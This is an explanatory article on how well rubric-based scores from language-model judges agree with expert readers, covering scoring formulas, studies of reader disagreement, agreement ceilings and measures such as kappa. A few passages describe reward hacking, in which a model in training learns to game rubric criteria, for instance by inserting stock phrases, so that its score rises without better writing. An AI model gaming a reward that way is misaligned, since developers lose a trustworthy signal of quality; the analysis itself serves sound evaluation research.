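# Do Rubric-Based Automated Scores of Writing Agree with Expert Readers?

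## What a rubric score is and what it is compared with

A rubric is a written set of criteria, such as "states a clear position", for scoring a text. The criteria are often weighted. A checklist is a rubric whose criteria are all answered yes or no. Teachers have long marked essays with rubrics. Since about 2023, developers of large language models (the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) have also used them to score what those models write, often with another language model as an automated judge. The judge gives a verdict on each criterion, and a formula combines the verdicts into a single number, the rubric score. How useful the score is depends on whether it tracks what skilled readers value in the same texts.

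Universities went through a similar change a generation earlier. Sadler (2009) recounts in *Indeterminacy in the use of preset criteria for assessment and grading* that lecturers in many fields used to judge a piece of work as a whole and place that judgement directly on the grading scale. From the mid-1990s they moved steadily towards grading criterion by criterion, because this made grades look less arbitrary and showed students the grounds for them. To educators, "rubric" often means a grid with criteria down the side and a description of each level of quality in the cells. People who work on language models use the word more loosely. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) defines a rubric as a structured set of explicit criteria for assessing model outputs, including both graded scales and lists of yes/no items.

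An overall judgment, which many papers call holistic, is a reader's verdict on the whole text, made without adding up scores for separate criteria. It matters whether that reader is an expert or a lay reader. Expert readers have professional training or practice in the kind of writing being judged, as editors, writing teachers and published novelists do. Lay readers, who include most crowd workers and online voters, have neither.

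### From verdicts to a number

In a typical set-up, a program sends the judge the assignment, the text and one criterion, and asks whether the text meets it. The program then repeats the request for the next criterion. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, an open-source toolkit for this kind of scoring, keep the requests separate so that the judge's opinion on one point does not colour its opinion on another. The judge returns "met" or "unmet" with a sentence or two of explanation, and ordinary code does the arithmetic:

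R = Σ(w × s) / Σw

Here s is 1 if the text meets a criterion and 0 if it does not, w is the weight of that criterion, and Σ means a sum over all the criteria. Dividing by the total weight keeps R between 0 and 1, so tasks with five criteria and tasks with twenty are scored on the same scale.

Suppose the assignment is a short letter to a local newspaper about library hours, and someone sends in this (invented) one:

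> The library should open on Sundays. Last Sunday I counted eleven people on its steps by noon, most of them teenagers, reading the opening hours on the door. The council puts the cost of a Sunday shift at £9,000 a year, which is less than it spent in April on flower beds for the roundabout.

| Criterion | Weight w | Verdict s | w × s |
|---|---|---|---|
| States a clear position | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Gives a reason backed by a specific fact | 3 | 1 | 3 |
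| Names an objection and answers it | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Uses at least two linking words such as "however" or "therefore" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Restates the position in the last sentence | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10 | | 8 |

The letter scores 8/10, or 0.8. With equal weights, the same verdicts on the same letter would give 3/5, or 0.6. The weights are somebody's opinion about what matters, and they affect the score considerably. A weighted sum also lets strengths make up for weaknesses. A letter that offered no fact in support of its position but met the other four criteria would still get 0.7. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* (2019), a study of marking in one department of the University of Nottingham, notes this as a known limit of weighted sums, which cannot express a rule such as "without a supporting fact, nothing else counts".

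The same formula appears in machine learning. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question and label each one. They set the weights by hand, giving "essential" criteria 1.0, "important" ones 0.7, "optional" ones 0.3 and "pitfall" ones 0.9. Pitfall criteria cover common errors and are worded positively ("the response avoids misinformation"), so a yes still earns points.

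Some rubric scores are calculated differently. *WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,239 writing tasks, has a judge score each text from 1 to 10 on five criteria made for that task, then takes the unweighted average. Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one mark out of ten, instead of summing scores for each criterion. That version gave the best overall results in their training experiments. It brings the automated score closer to an overall judgment, but nobody can see how much each criterion counted.

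### What people do with the scores

Grading students is the oldest use. Rao and Callison-Burch tested their toolkit on answers to four college chemistry questions, which human graders had marked against 27 yes/no criteria. With Google's Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the verdicts matched the human ones in 78.0% of 819 decisions, and in 80.7% once the judge had seen five marked examples. The judge and the human graders therefore disagreed on roughly one verdict in five, and a mark that is too high for one student does not make up for a mark that is too low for another. Sadler points out that grades stay on a transcript, can shape a career and affect how hard students work afterwards. Rao and Callison-Burch note in their ethics statement that those who deploy automated scoring get the lower costs, while those it evaluates bear the risk of a biased judge.

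Developers also use rubric scores to rank models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that every model attempts. Random error matters much less here because it mostly averages out. If the judge's score on each WritingBench task were off by about a point, independently and in either direction, the average over all 1,239 tasks would be off by only about 0.03. Averaging does not remove a consistent bias, however. In the table that Wu and colleagues published, DeepSeek-R1 averaged 8.55 and Qwen-Max 8.37, so a judge that slightly favored one model's style could produce the whole gap. On 65 research questions, Rao and Callison-Burch found Google's research assistant ahead of OpenAI's under two different judges, but the lead was statistically significant under only one of them. Such an error affects whoever picks a model by its rank, and anyone with the texts can rerun the comparison with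 another judge.

In training, the score becomes a reward, the quantity that the training process raises. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 16 answers to each prompt, scored them, and adjusted the model to make answers like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Scoring errors have a different effect in training because the model's writing changes in response to them. If a judge wrongly gives credit whenever a text contains "in conclusion", a few students in a classroom get a point they did not earn, and a model that often uses the phrase scores slightly higher on a benchmark. But a model in training will tend to learn to use the phrase everywhere, so an error that affected one text in fifty may then affect nearly all of them.

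### Three questions about one score

A claim that a rubric score "agrees with humans" can mean that the judge applies each criterion correctly, that the total matches an expert reader's overall judgment of the same text, or that this match holds after someone trains a model to raise the score. Each of these can be true without the next being true.

To find out whether an automated judge applies the criteria correctly, a researcher has people give verdicts on the same criteria and counts how often their verdicts match the judge's. Agreement among several automated judges is no substitute, because they can all misread a criterion in the same way. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports an experiment in which clarifying the wording of existing rubrics, without any human data, increased the judges' agreement with one another but not with people.

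For the match between the total and an overall judgment, go back to the library letter. Its writer learns that it scored 0.8, looks up the two missing points, and sends a new draft:

> The library should open on Sundays. Moreover, there is a reason for this, which is that eleven people were on the steps on Sunday, and eleven is a significant number of people to be on steps. However, some people argue that a Sunday shift would cost £9,000 a year. Therefore, it is important to consider that the council also spent money on flower beds, and that this money was more than £9,000. In conclusion, the library should open on Sundays.

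The redraft takes a position, supports a reason with a fact, answers an objection, uses linking words and returns to its opening point at the end. A judge that marks all five criteria as met is correct, and the score is 1.0. But the redraft is plainly the worse letter. It no longer mentions the teenagers, the joke about the flower beds no longer works, and one sentence, printed twice, earns four of the ten points because two criteria reward the same thing. The score therefore applies the rubric correctly but does not match an overall judgment of the letter's quality.

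Adding a criterion with a negative weight, such as "repeats itself", could fix this. There are two common ways to score it. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a text that avoids the fault earns points equal to the size of the negative weight, and the divisor includes those points. Rao and Callison-Burch instead subtract a penalty when the fault is present and divide by the positive weights only. With a weight of −2, the letter and its redraft tie at 0.83 under the first method and at 0.80 under the second. A weight of −3 puts the original ahead. But whoever adds this criterion and picks −3 has already read both drafts and decided which is better, and the change makes the rubric match that judgment only for this pair of texts.

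Sadler argues that this problem is built into the method. Published rubrics for written work commonly have 6 to 12 criteria, while a pool he once assembled from existing lists had more than 50 and was still incomplete. Any usable rubric is therefore only a sample of the possible criteria, and some texts will be good or bad because of something it leaves out. He proposes a strict test of whether a set of criteria is sufficient. Nobody should be able to find or write an outstanding work that fails to excel on some of them, or a work that is strong on all of them and still not good. The redraft, which took a few minutes to write, shows that the rubric fails the second part of this test.

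An invented letter cannot show how often this happens with real texts. Academics who spoke with Sadler recognised the experience of finding an essay "brilliant" when its marks on the criteria were unremarkable, and of finding one mediocre when its marks were high throughout. He claims only that such cases exist and gives no rate. *When LLM Essays Outscore Student Essays* (2026) reports a small case from Korea. Three undergraduates majoring in Korean language and literature used a 100-point rubric to score six student essays and 24 essays by four language models. The models' essays had a higher average total, mainly because they earned more points for formal features and organisation. The students' essays had the highest or joint-highest average on both creativity criteria and on natural phrasing, though the three readers agreed only weakly about those. No automated judge took part, so the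 models' lead came from the rubric, its weights and its human readers. The case shows that a total can hide opposite results on different criteria, but six student essays are too few to say much about student writing in general.

Larger comparisons suggest that agreement with human readers depends heavily on the rubric. Wu and colleagues asked five trained annotators with a background in linguistics to choose between two responses to each of 300 tasks, then checked how often the automated scores led to the same choice. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge in both conditions, agreement was 65% under one general set of criteria for all tasks and 87% under criteria written for each task. The annotators were not editors or working writers, so expert readers might have chosen differently.

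Overall judgments are an imperfect standard of comparison. *Modeling Holistic Marks With Analytic Rubrics* observes that a single mark can hide each marker's private criteria, and that the claims made for overall marking are largely untested. The department in that study had staff state in advance how much each criterion should count. The researchers then estimated from 3,436 marked exam essays how much each criterion seemed to count in practice, and the two rankings differed at the top. Markers may weigh criteria in ways they would not defend, or they may mark well but describe poorly how they do it. Human rubric totals are also imperfect, since Sadler reports that teachers whose total contradicts their overall impression often adjust the criterion marks until the two match. A researcher who compares an automated total with a teacher's total may therefore be comparing it with the teacher's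 overall judgment.

Training can weaken the agreement between rubric scores and expert readers. Suppose the two rank a thousand ordinary letters in much the same order. The people who wrote those letters were not writing for the score, but the person who wrote the redraft was, and a model in training goes through the same kind of revision many thousands of times. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* therefore calls the rubric score a proxy objective, meaning a stand-in for the quality the developer wants. The score can rise while the quality does not.

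Rescoring with a different judge can help show how much of a gain is real. Rao and Callison-Burch trained a small model on rubric scores for following complex instructions. On 81 prompts outside the training set, its average score from the judge that had supplied the training rewards rose from 0.756 to 0.795. They had used those same prompts to choose the best of ten checkpoints, which inflates the gain. When they generated new answers and had a different judge score them, the gain was 0.023, too small to distinguish from chance. Because the answers had also changed, the smaller gain cannot be attributed entirely to the change of judge. Both judges were also language models using the same rubrics, so comparing them would not have revealed a fault in the criteria.

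## Choosing expert readers and finding out how far they agree

Before comparing an automated score with expert readers, a researcher has to decide who will read the texts, how many people will read each one, whether they will know who or what wrote it, and whether they will give an overall judgment or score separate criteria. The researcher also has to measure how far the readers agree with one another, because an automated score can't agree with all of them when they contradict each other.

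The choice of readers depends on the question. To check whether a judge correctly applies a criterion such as "gives a reason backed by a specific fact", a researcher needs readers who have studied that criterion and practised on examples. To check whether the total matches an overall judgment, the researcher needs readers who have not yet seen the rubric, since it may influence what they value in the writing. Overall impressions can also influence criterion marks, as with the teachers in Sadler's account who adjusted the marks to fit their impression. Using different people for the two tasks avoids both problems.

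### How widely readers differ

The classic study of disagreement among readers is *Factors in Judgments of Writing Ability* (Diederich, French and Carlton, 1961), from the Educational Testing Service (ETS), the American organisation behind many admissions tests. In the study, 53 readers graded the same 300 papers by college freshmen on a nine-grade scale. The readers were college English teachers, social scientists, natural scientists, writers and editors, lawyers and business executives. The researchers left the grading uncontrolled to see how opinions differed among academics and the educated public.

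Every paper received at least five different grades, and 94% received seven, eight or all nine. This spread is partly due to the size of the panel, since a few unusual grades among 53 readers are enough to fill almost the whole scale. The correlation between readers is a better measure of agreement. It is 1 when two readers' grades rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. The median across pairs of readers was 0.31, and at that level one reader's grades account for only about a tenth of the variation in another's.

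Some of the disagreement was systematic. Diederich and his co-authors used factor analysis, which looks for groups of readers whose grades rise and fall together, and found a substantial core of agreement on general merit plus five "schools of thought". *Paul B. Diederich?* (Haswell, 2014) lists these as ideas, mechanics, organization, wording and flavor. An earlier ETS analysis, *A Factor Analysis of English Essay Readers* (Torgerson and Green, 1950), also found considerable general agreement among 20 readers of 38 essays, along with three weak groupings that Torgerson and Green acknowledged might be due to chance.

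Professional field mattered less than one might expect, since readers in each field agreed slightly better with the English teachers than with one another. A lawyer's grades, for example, were a little closer to a typical English teacher's than to another lawyer's. This may be because the English teachers graded more consistently, which would raise their correlation with everyone.

### Training readers to agree

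Readers who have learned a common standard agree much more. The National Writing Project, an American network that trains teachers of writing, scores student papers from 1 to 6 for overall quality and also scores six attributes: content, structure, stance, sentence fluency, diction and conventions. Its scorers study the rubric, discuss sample papers and practise until their scores reach a required level of accuracy. Experienced colleagues monitor them during scoring and recalibrate them after long breaks.

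Bang (2013), in *Reliability of National Writing Project's Analytic Writing Continuum Assessment System*, examined more than 9,000 papers that two scorers had read. The two scores were within one point of each other 89% to 93% of the time, depending on the attribute. Bang counted this as agreement because two people who both place a paper between 4 and 5 may round in different directions. But scores can easily fall this close by chance. Two scorers who picked numbers from 1 to 6 at random would be within a point of each other 44% of the time. If they ignored the papers but gave mostly 3s and 4s (say 5%, 15%, 30%, 30%, 15% and 5% across the six scores), the rate would be 62%. Bang's rates are well above both figures, but they are weaker evidence of agreement than the same rates of identical scores would be.

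A second set of 498 papers went to two new scorers in each of four years. The sum of each year's two scores correlated at 0.73 to 0.83 between years. These figures are not directly comparable with the 0.31 from 1961, because they come from sums of two scores and from selected papers. The Project had chosen papers on which earlier scorers agreed within a point on at least six of the seven scores, and had picked similar numbers at every level from 1 to 6. Both choices raise correlations, because the papers are easier to agree on and vary more widely in quality. Bang also worked for the Project. Even so, the gap is wide enough that training probably explains a good part of it.

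Some of that gain comes from more careful reading, and some from scorers setting aside their own preferences. The resulting agreement measures how consistently people can apply the Project's standard, which a researcher needs to know when checking an automated judge criterion by criterion. Experts who had never seen the rubric might still rank the papers in a different order.

In Bang's data, a single underlying factor explained about 88% of the variation in the six attribute scores, so a paper that scored high on diction almost always scored high on structure too. The analysis cannot show whether good student writers are simply good at most things or a scorer's general impression affects every attribute score. Bang concedes that the attributes overlap and says that the overall score alone would be enough if the only purpose were to rank papers. The Project keeps all seven scores because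 teachers use the separate ones to decide what to teach.

### How the choice of reader changes the result

Chakrabarty and Dhillon (2026), in *Can Good Writing Be Generative?*, showed the same pairs of texts to experts and lay readers. The experts were 28 writers, almost all students or graduates of leading American master's programmes in creative writing. They first wrote 150 passages of 200 to 450 words, each imitating one of 50 acclaimed authors. They worked from 20 sample excerpts, a description of the author's style and an outline of the passage's content. Three language models, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, each wrote 50 passages from the same instructions.

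In a second condition, the researchers further trained (fine-tuned) GPT-4o on the books of each of 30 living authors, which gave 90 more pairs of human and AI passages. Three of the 28 writers and five of 131 college-educated lay readers from the United States and Britain judged each pair. No writer judged their own work. The majority decided which passage was better written. In a separate task, readers also saw the author's original passage and chose the closer imitation. All the models date from 2024, so the results are better evidence about readers than about current systems.

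| Share of pairs in which the majority chose the human passage | Experts | Lay readers |
|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, models given instructions only | 82.7% | 44.0% |
| Writing quality, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 37.8% | 31.1% |
| Closeness to the author's style, models given instructions only | 72.0% | 52.7% |
| Closeness to the author's style, fine-tuned GPT-4o | 18.9% | 20.0% |

When the models had only instructions, the experts clearly preferred the human writers, while the lay readers leaned slightly towards the AI. According to the paper's abstract, lay judges "consistently preferred AI writing", but the main text reports no clear preference in this condition. The numbers support the main text, since readers with no preference would split 150 pairs at least as unevenly as 44% to 56% about one time in six. After fine-tuning, both groups preferred the AI passages, and the difference between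 the groups was no longer statistically significant.

The choice of reader also changed which model ranked first. Before fine-tuning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best with the experts, while GPT-4o, which won only 12% of its pairs with the experts, did best with the lay readers. Each model had only 50 passages, so its exact rank is uncertain. Fine-tuning then raised GPT-4o's share of wins with the experts about fivefold but did not significantly change its results with the lay readers, so a study with lay readers alone would have missed most of the improvement.

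The reasons readers gave for their choices help explain the difference. Lay readers tended to favor passages that flowed well and were easy to follow. One of them complained that the sentences in an imitation of David Foster Wallace were unbearably long, though long sentences are a hallmark of his style. The experts wrote longer explanations (126 words on average, against 79) and pointed to particular lines more often. They discussed the narrator's point of view, images and syntax, and marked down repetition and overwriting. Two experts who read the same imitation of Annie Ernaux independently objected to its over-explanation. Criteria such as "clear" and "well organised" are easy to put in a rubric, but a rubric made mostly of them would probably match the lay readers' preferences better than the experts'.

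Chakrabarty and Dhillon did not tell any of the readers which passages came from a model, because earlier research had found that people judge a text differently when they believe AI wrote it. They also left the authors' original passages out of the quality comparison, since a reader might recognise them or find them online. The researchers suggest that clichés, awkward phrasing and ornamental language still helped the experts tell the prompted AI passages from the human ones, and that fine-tuning removed these signs. Some of the 82.7% may therefore reflect experts marking passages down because they recognised them as AI text, although clichés are also a fair reason to prefer the other passage.

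The experts also agreed with one another more than the lay readers did about writing quality. The experts' kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.41 and 0.67, while the lay readers' was between 0.07 and 0.22. Disagreement among readers limits how closely any automated judge can match them.

### The agreement ceiling for correlations

The agreement ceiling is the highest agreement that any judge could reach, given how far the experts differ among themselves. For scores, it follows from a standard model in test theory, which Bang also uses. A reader's score X is the sum of T, the value that readers in general would give the text, and E, that reader's error:

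X = T + E

Reliability, r, is the share of the variation in X that comes from T:

r = Var(T) / Var(X)

Nobody can observe T directly, but two readers are enough to estimate r. If their errors are independent and equally large, their scores have only T in common, and the correlation between the scores equals r.

Now imagine a perfect judge that always gives T. Because E is unrelated to T, the covariance of T and X is just Var(T), so the judge's correlation with one reader is:

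Var(T) / (SD(T) × SD(X)) = SD(T) / SD(X) = √r

Here SD is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. With the 0.31 that Diederich and his co-authors found, the ceiling is √0.31, or 0.56. A correlation of 0.50 between a judge and one of their readers would therefore be close to the best possible result, even though it would look mediocre. The ceiling is higher than 0.31 because a second reader makes errors and the perfect judge does not.

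Averaging several readers raises the ceiling, because independent errors partly cancel out. With k readers, the error variance falls to 1/k of its former size, and the reliability of the average is:

r(k) = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

This is the Spearman–Brown formula, and Bang's results fit it well. About 80% of the variation in a single scorer's marks came from real differences between papers, so the formula predicts a reliability of 1.6/1.8, or 0.89, for two scorers. Bang reports 0.88 to 0.91.

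### The agreement ceiling for pairs

When experts choose between two texts, a similar argument uses probabilities. Suppose that for each pair there is a shared preference, the text that most experts would choose, and that each expert picks it with probability q. Two experts agree if both pick it or if both miss it:

agreement = q² + (1 − q)²

If experts agree on 68% of pairs, solving for q gives 0.8, since 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. A perfect judge, one that always picks the shared preference, would therefore match a single expert on 80% of pairs. In general, with a for the rate at which two experts agree:

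q = (1 + √(2a − 1)) / 2

Here two experts agree 68% of the time, so a judge that matches one expert at that rate does as well as a second expert would. A judge that reaches 75% agrees with that expert more often than a colleague does, but this does not make it a better reader than the experts. It may only be more consistent, and it is still below the 80% ceiling.

When both options come up equally often, 2a − 1 equals kappa, so the ceiling can also be calculated from a published kappa. The lay readers in Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experiment had kappas of 0.07 to 0.22, which roughly implies that one lay reader matched the lay group's shared preference on only 63% to 73% of pairs. This is one reason to use five lay readers and take the majority.

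The table shows how both ceilings rise with the number of readers, using the readers' average score for correlations and their majority vote for pairs.

| Readers per text or pair | Correlation ceiling if two readers correlate at 0.31 | Correlation ceiling if two readers correlate at 0.80 | Pair ceiling if two experts agree on 68% of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.56 | 0.89 | 80% |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 90% |
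| 5 | 0.83 | 0.98 | 94% |
| 9 | 0.90 | 0.99 | 98% |

Extra readers help most where individual readers disagree most. A third reader adds little when the scorers are trained, like the National Writing Project's, and the money is better spent on more texts. Untrained readers like those in the 1961 study disagree so much that comparing a judge with one person's grades is a very weak test of the judge.

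### When the ceilings are wrong

The pair formula assumes that every pair is equally hard to judge, but some pairs set a good text against a poor one and others are nearly tied. In an extreme case, all experts would agree on 36% of pairs and choose at random on the other 64%. Two experts would again agree on 68% of pairs (36% plus half of 64%). A perfect judge would also match one expert on only 68%, because nobody can predict a random choice, and adding readers would not raise that figure. When two experts agree on 68% of pairs, the highest rate at which a judge could match one expert is therefore between 68% and 80%, and it reaches 80% only if all pairs are equally hard.

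Three readers per pair are too few to tell which case applies, because all three would agree on 52% of pairs in either case. Five readers could distinguish the cases, because all five would agree on 33% of pairs if every pair were equally hard and on 40% in the coin-flip case. A few hundred pairs are enough to detect this difference.

Both derivations also assume that readers make independent errors. Bang's review of earlier research cites evidence that length, spelling and handwriting affect the scores people give. If most experts favor the longer text regardless of its quality, they will agree more often, and the formulas will count that habit as part of their shared preference. Using typed copies of similar length reduces this problem. A reader who has heard a colleague's opinion also no longer gives an independent verdict, so researchers should record each reader's verdict before any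 discussion.

Shared training can have a similar effect. Nearly all of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts trained in the same kind of programme, and one said that students arrive having read the same books. Their kappa shows how closely a judge could match writers with that background. Magazine editors or novelists trained elsewhere might agree with each other just as well but prefer different passages.

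The correlation ceiling depends on the texts as well as the readers. Suppose two readers' scores correlate at 0.80 on essays ranging from very weak to excellent, and the same readers then score essays with half that spread in quality. The variance of T falls to a quarter while the errors stay the same size, so reliability drops from 0.80 to 0.50 and the ceiling from 0.89 to 0.71. A benchmark that compares several strong models may have a similarly narrow spread. The researcher therefore needs to measure expert agreement on the texts being compared rather than use a figure from another study.

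### Error or difference of taste

Some of the differences between one reader and the group, which have all counted as error so far, may be differences in taste. Two editors can read the same story carefully and still disagree about it because one loves spare prose and the other loves ornate prose. Diederich and his co-authors found that more than half of the variation in grades was either random or peculiar to individual readers, but they did not separate the two.

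One way to separate stable personal taste from random variation is to have the same readers grade the same texts again after they have forgotten their first grades. Suppose readers' grades correlate at 0.31 with one another's and at 0.70 with their own earlier grades (the 0.70 is invented). Then 31% of the variation is shared, 39% is stable personal taste and 30% is random. A judge that perfectly predicted only the shared preference could reach a correlation of √0.31, or 0.56, with one reader's grades. A judge that also predicted that reader's taste could reach √0.70, or 0.84.

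A difference in strictness is not the same as a difference in taste. Bannihatti Kumar, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Curiosity-Driven LLM-as-a-Judge for Personalized Creative Judgment*, describe an expert's yes/no verdict on a story with this model:

log-odds of "yes" = f(story) + b(reader, story)

The first term is the evidence in the story, and the second is the reader's leniency, which may vary from story to story. A reader who is equally strict with every story says "no" more often but ranks the stories in the usual order. This lowers agreement on yes/no verdicts but doesn't affect correlations or choices between pairs. Leniency that varies with the reader's taste does change the order.

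Bannihatti Kumar and colleagues tried to build a judge that adapts to individual experts. They used 48 stories that experts had assessed with tests adapted from the Torrance Test of Creative Thinking. The experts agreed only moderately on single tests (kappa 0.41) and better on each story's total (a correlation of 0.69). The researchers compared their method with ordinary fine-tuning on five of the tests, with three expert verdicts on each. Their largest model's kappa with the individual expert was 0.17 after ordinary fine-tuning and 0.43 with their method. This gain is weak evidence that the experts had stable tastes, because the ordinary version was also given the expert's identity, and the improved version relied on an extra signal computed from the expert's own written explanation, which may well have revealed the verdict.

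Talking through disagreements is a more traditional approach. Diederich developed a weighted rubric from the five factors in the 1961 study, and meant it as a "common vocabulary" to help teachers resolve their differences. Later scholars, including Haswell, criticised the study as reductive for boiling readers' reactions down to those factors, though Haswell now thinks this partly unfair. If one reader points out a contradiction that another missed and the second changes their verdict, the disagreement came from an error. If the second reader had already noticed the contradiction and still prefers the text, the disagreement is probably a matter of taste. The distinction is not always clear. After learning which passages were AI-written, one of Chakrabarty and Dhillon's experts worried that they had looked mainly for readability and might have chosen the easier passage over the more original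 one. The expert may have been correcting a careless judgment, or may have changed their mind because of the source.

When experts disagree because their tastes differ, averaging their votes can mislead. If 60% of experts prefer spare prose and 40% prefer ornate prose, the majority of a large panel will choose the spare version nearly every time. A judge that always chose the spare version would then almost always match the panel's verdict, but it would disagree with 40% of experts. Researchers can guard against this by publishing each reader's vote along with the majority verdict.

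## Measuring agreement between a score and expert readers

Researchers can summarize how well an automated judge's verdicts agree with the experts' in a single number. Papers use several such measures, and the same judge can look excellent on one and useless on another.

### Yes/no verdicts

Percent agreement is the share of texts that get the same verdict from both sides. Suppose a panel of experts and a judge each decide whether 100 short stories are good enough for a magazine:

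| | Experts pass | Experts fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 73 | 17 | 90 |
| Judge fails | 7 | 3 | 10 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

They agree on 73 + 3 = 76 stories, or 76%. Nearly all of this agreement could arise without anyone reading the stories, because both sides pass most of them. If the judge passed 90% of stories at random and the experts passed 80% at random, both would pass 0.9 × 0.8 = 72% and both would fail 0.1 × 0.2 = 2%, which makes 74%. Cohen's kappa corrects for this chance agreement:

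κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e) = (0.76 − 0.74) / (1 − 0.74) = 0.08

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. The kappa is close to zero because the judge failed only 3 of the 20 stories that the experts failed. A judge that passed every story would agree with the experts on 80% of stories, which is more often than this judge did, but its kappa would be exactly 0.

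Kappa can mislead when one verdict is rare. Suppose experts find an invented quotation in 2 reports out of 100, and the judge flags 2 different reports. They agree on 96 reports, but chance agreement is 0.98² + 0.02², or 96.08%, so kappa is −0.02. A judge that tossed a coin for each report would have a similar kappa but raise about 49 false alarms instead of 2. In *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, Gemini-3-Flash had a kappa of 0.85 with human annotators on one kind of violation and slightly below zero on two rare kinds, despite high raw agreement. When faults are rare, counts of faults caught, faults missed and false alarms are clearer than kappa.

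An average kappa can also hide low agreement on some criteria. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed chatbot replies to users showing signs of psychosis. Their average kappa with the human consensus was 0.66, but on individual criteria it ranged from 0.34 to 1.00.

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, compared percent agreement with kappa for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that experts had compared in pairs. About 85% agreement corresponded to a kappa of only about 0.48. However, the percentage leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie, while the kappa appears to include them. Without ties, and with each side winning half the time, 85% agreement would give a kappa of 0.70. A good part of the gap therefore probably comes from ties rather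 than from kappa's correction for chance.

### Graded scores

When readers give marks on a scale, a near miss should count for less than a large error. Quadratic weighted kappa, the usual measure in automated essay scoring, does this by squaring the difference:

κ_w = 1 − Σ(w_ij × O_ij) / Σ(w_ij × E_ij), with w_ij = (i − j)² / (L − 1)²

O_ij is the share of texts that the experts score i and the judge scores j. E_ij is the share we would expect if the two sets of scores were unrelated. L is the number of levels on the scale. A difference of two points counts four times as much as a difference of one, and a difference of three counts nine times as much.

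Rank correlation ignores the marks themselves and compares only the order of the texts. Spearman's version replaces each mark with its rank. With n texts, no ties and d for the difference between a text's two ranks, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's version counts pairs of texts. If the judge and the experts put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then:

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

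Suppose experts give five essays 2, 4, 5, 6 and 8 out of 10, and a judge gives them 4, 6, 7, 8 and 10. The order is identical, so both rank correlations are 1, but every score is two points too high. If the pass mark is 6, the experts pass two essays and the judge passes four. Quadratic weighted kappa is lower than 1 because it takes the size of the differences into account. The average squared difference between the two scores for the same essay is 4, against 12 if the judge's scores were shuffled among the essays, so κ_w = 1 − 4/12, or 0.67. *Beyond Holistic Scores* (2026), a study of essay scoring, classifies 0.67 as "substantial" agreement, although none of the judge's scores here match the experts'.

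Like the agreement ceiling, κ_w depends on how widely the essays vary in quality. If the experts' scores were 4, 5, 5, 5 and 6, and the judge was again two points too high each time, κ_w would fall to 0.17. *Quadratic Weighted Kappa Is Not Enough for Evaluating Automated Essay Scoring Models*, by Albatarni and Elsayed, shows that the measure can be unstable or misleading depending on the size of the dataset, the balance of scores and the range of the scale. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (2025), a study of graduate students' English, also reports the share of scores within one point of each other, because human and automated scores both clustered near their averages. But clustered scores can easily fall within a point of each other by chance, as with the National Writing Project's scorers.

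The standardised mean difference is a simple check for scores that are too high or too low overall. It divides the average gap between judge and experts by the standard deviation of the scores. *Automated Essay Scoring Incorporating Annotations from Automated Feedback Systems* (2025) reports it alongside kappa. In the first set of five essays, the gap and the standard deviation are both 2, so the judge's scores are on average one standard deviation too high.

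An automated judge's scores can correlate strongly with reference scores and still often differ from them. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Gemini-3-Flash on 100 synthetic chatbot conversations with synthetic reference labels. Its total scores averaged 0.17 above the reference scores on a scale from 0 to 1, yet their rank correlation was 0.81. On the four graded criteria, it matched the reference level exactly only 38% to 58% of the time but was within one level 85% to 93% of the time. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 36 of 54 judges had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but only 27 of those passed a test that compared their kappa with the agreement among humans.

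### Choices between two texts

Pairwise accuracy is the share of pairs in which the judge prefers the text that the experts preferred:

pairwise accuracy = pairs with the same preference / all pairs

Guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. If a study compares every text with every other and there are no ties, Kendall's τ is twice the accuracy minus 1, so an accuracy of 80% corresponds to a τ of 0.60.

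The main weakness of this measure is that it depends on how hard the pairs are. A judge that always picks the better text in 70 easy pairs and guesses on 30 close ones will be right about 85% of the time, but it can't help anyone choose between two good drafts. Researchers should therefore report accuracy on close pairs separately, and use the experts' votes to decide which pairs are close.

The order in which the judge sees the texts can also affect its choice. Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, had five judges compare each pair of answers in both orders, and counted a tie if the two verdicts differed. Depending on the judge, the verdicts matched for 78.5% to 89.4% of pairs. Repeating a comparison in the same order would miss this problem. Norman and colleagues found two judges that strongly favored one position despite a test-retest reliability above 0.95.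 One of them, Qwen 3 8B, chose the answer in its favored position about 69% of the time.

### Single texts and rankings of models

A judge that is only slightly better than chance on single pairs can still rank models well. Suppose one model is better than another on every prompt, and a judge picks the better answer 58% of the time, with independent errors. Over 101 prompts, it will name the better model if it is right on at least 51:

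P = Σ (from k = 51 to 101) C(101, k) × 0.58^k × 0.42^(101 − k) ≈ 0.95

C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k prompts out of 101. The judge would be wrong on about 42 prompts but still pick the right model about 95% of the time.

Real models are rarely that easy to separate. If the better model wins on only 60% of prompts, a judge that is right 58% of the time will favor it on 51.6% of prompts (0.6 × 0.58 + 0.4 × 0.42). The judge's majority choice over 101 prompts will then be the better model only about 63% of the time, and reaching 95% would take about 2,600 prompts.

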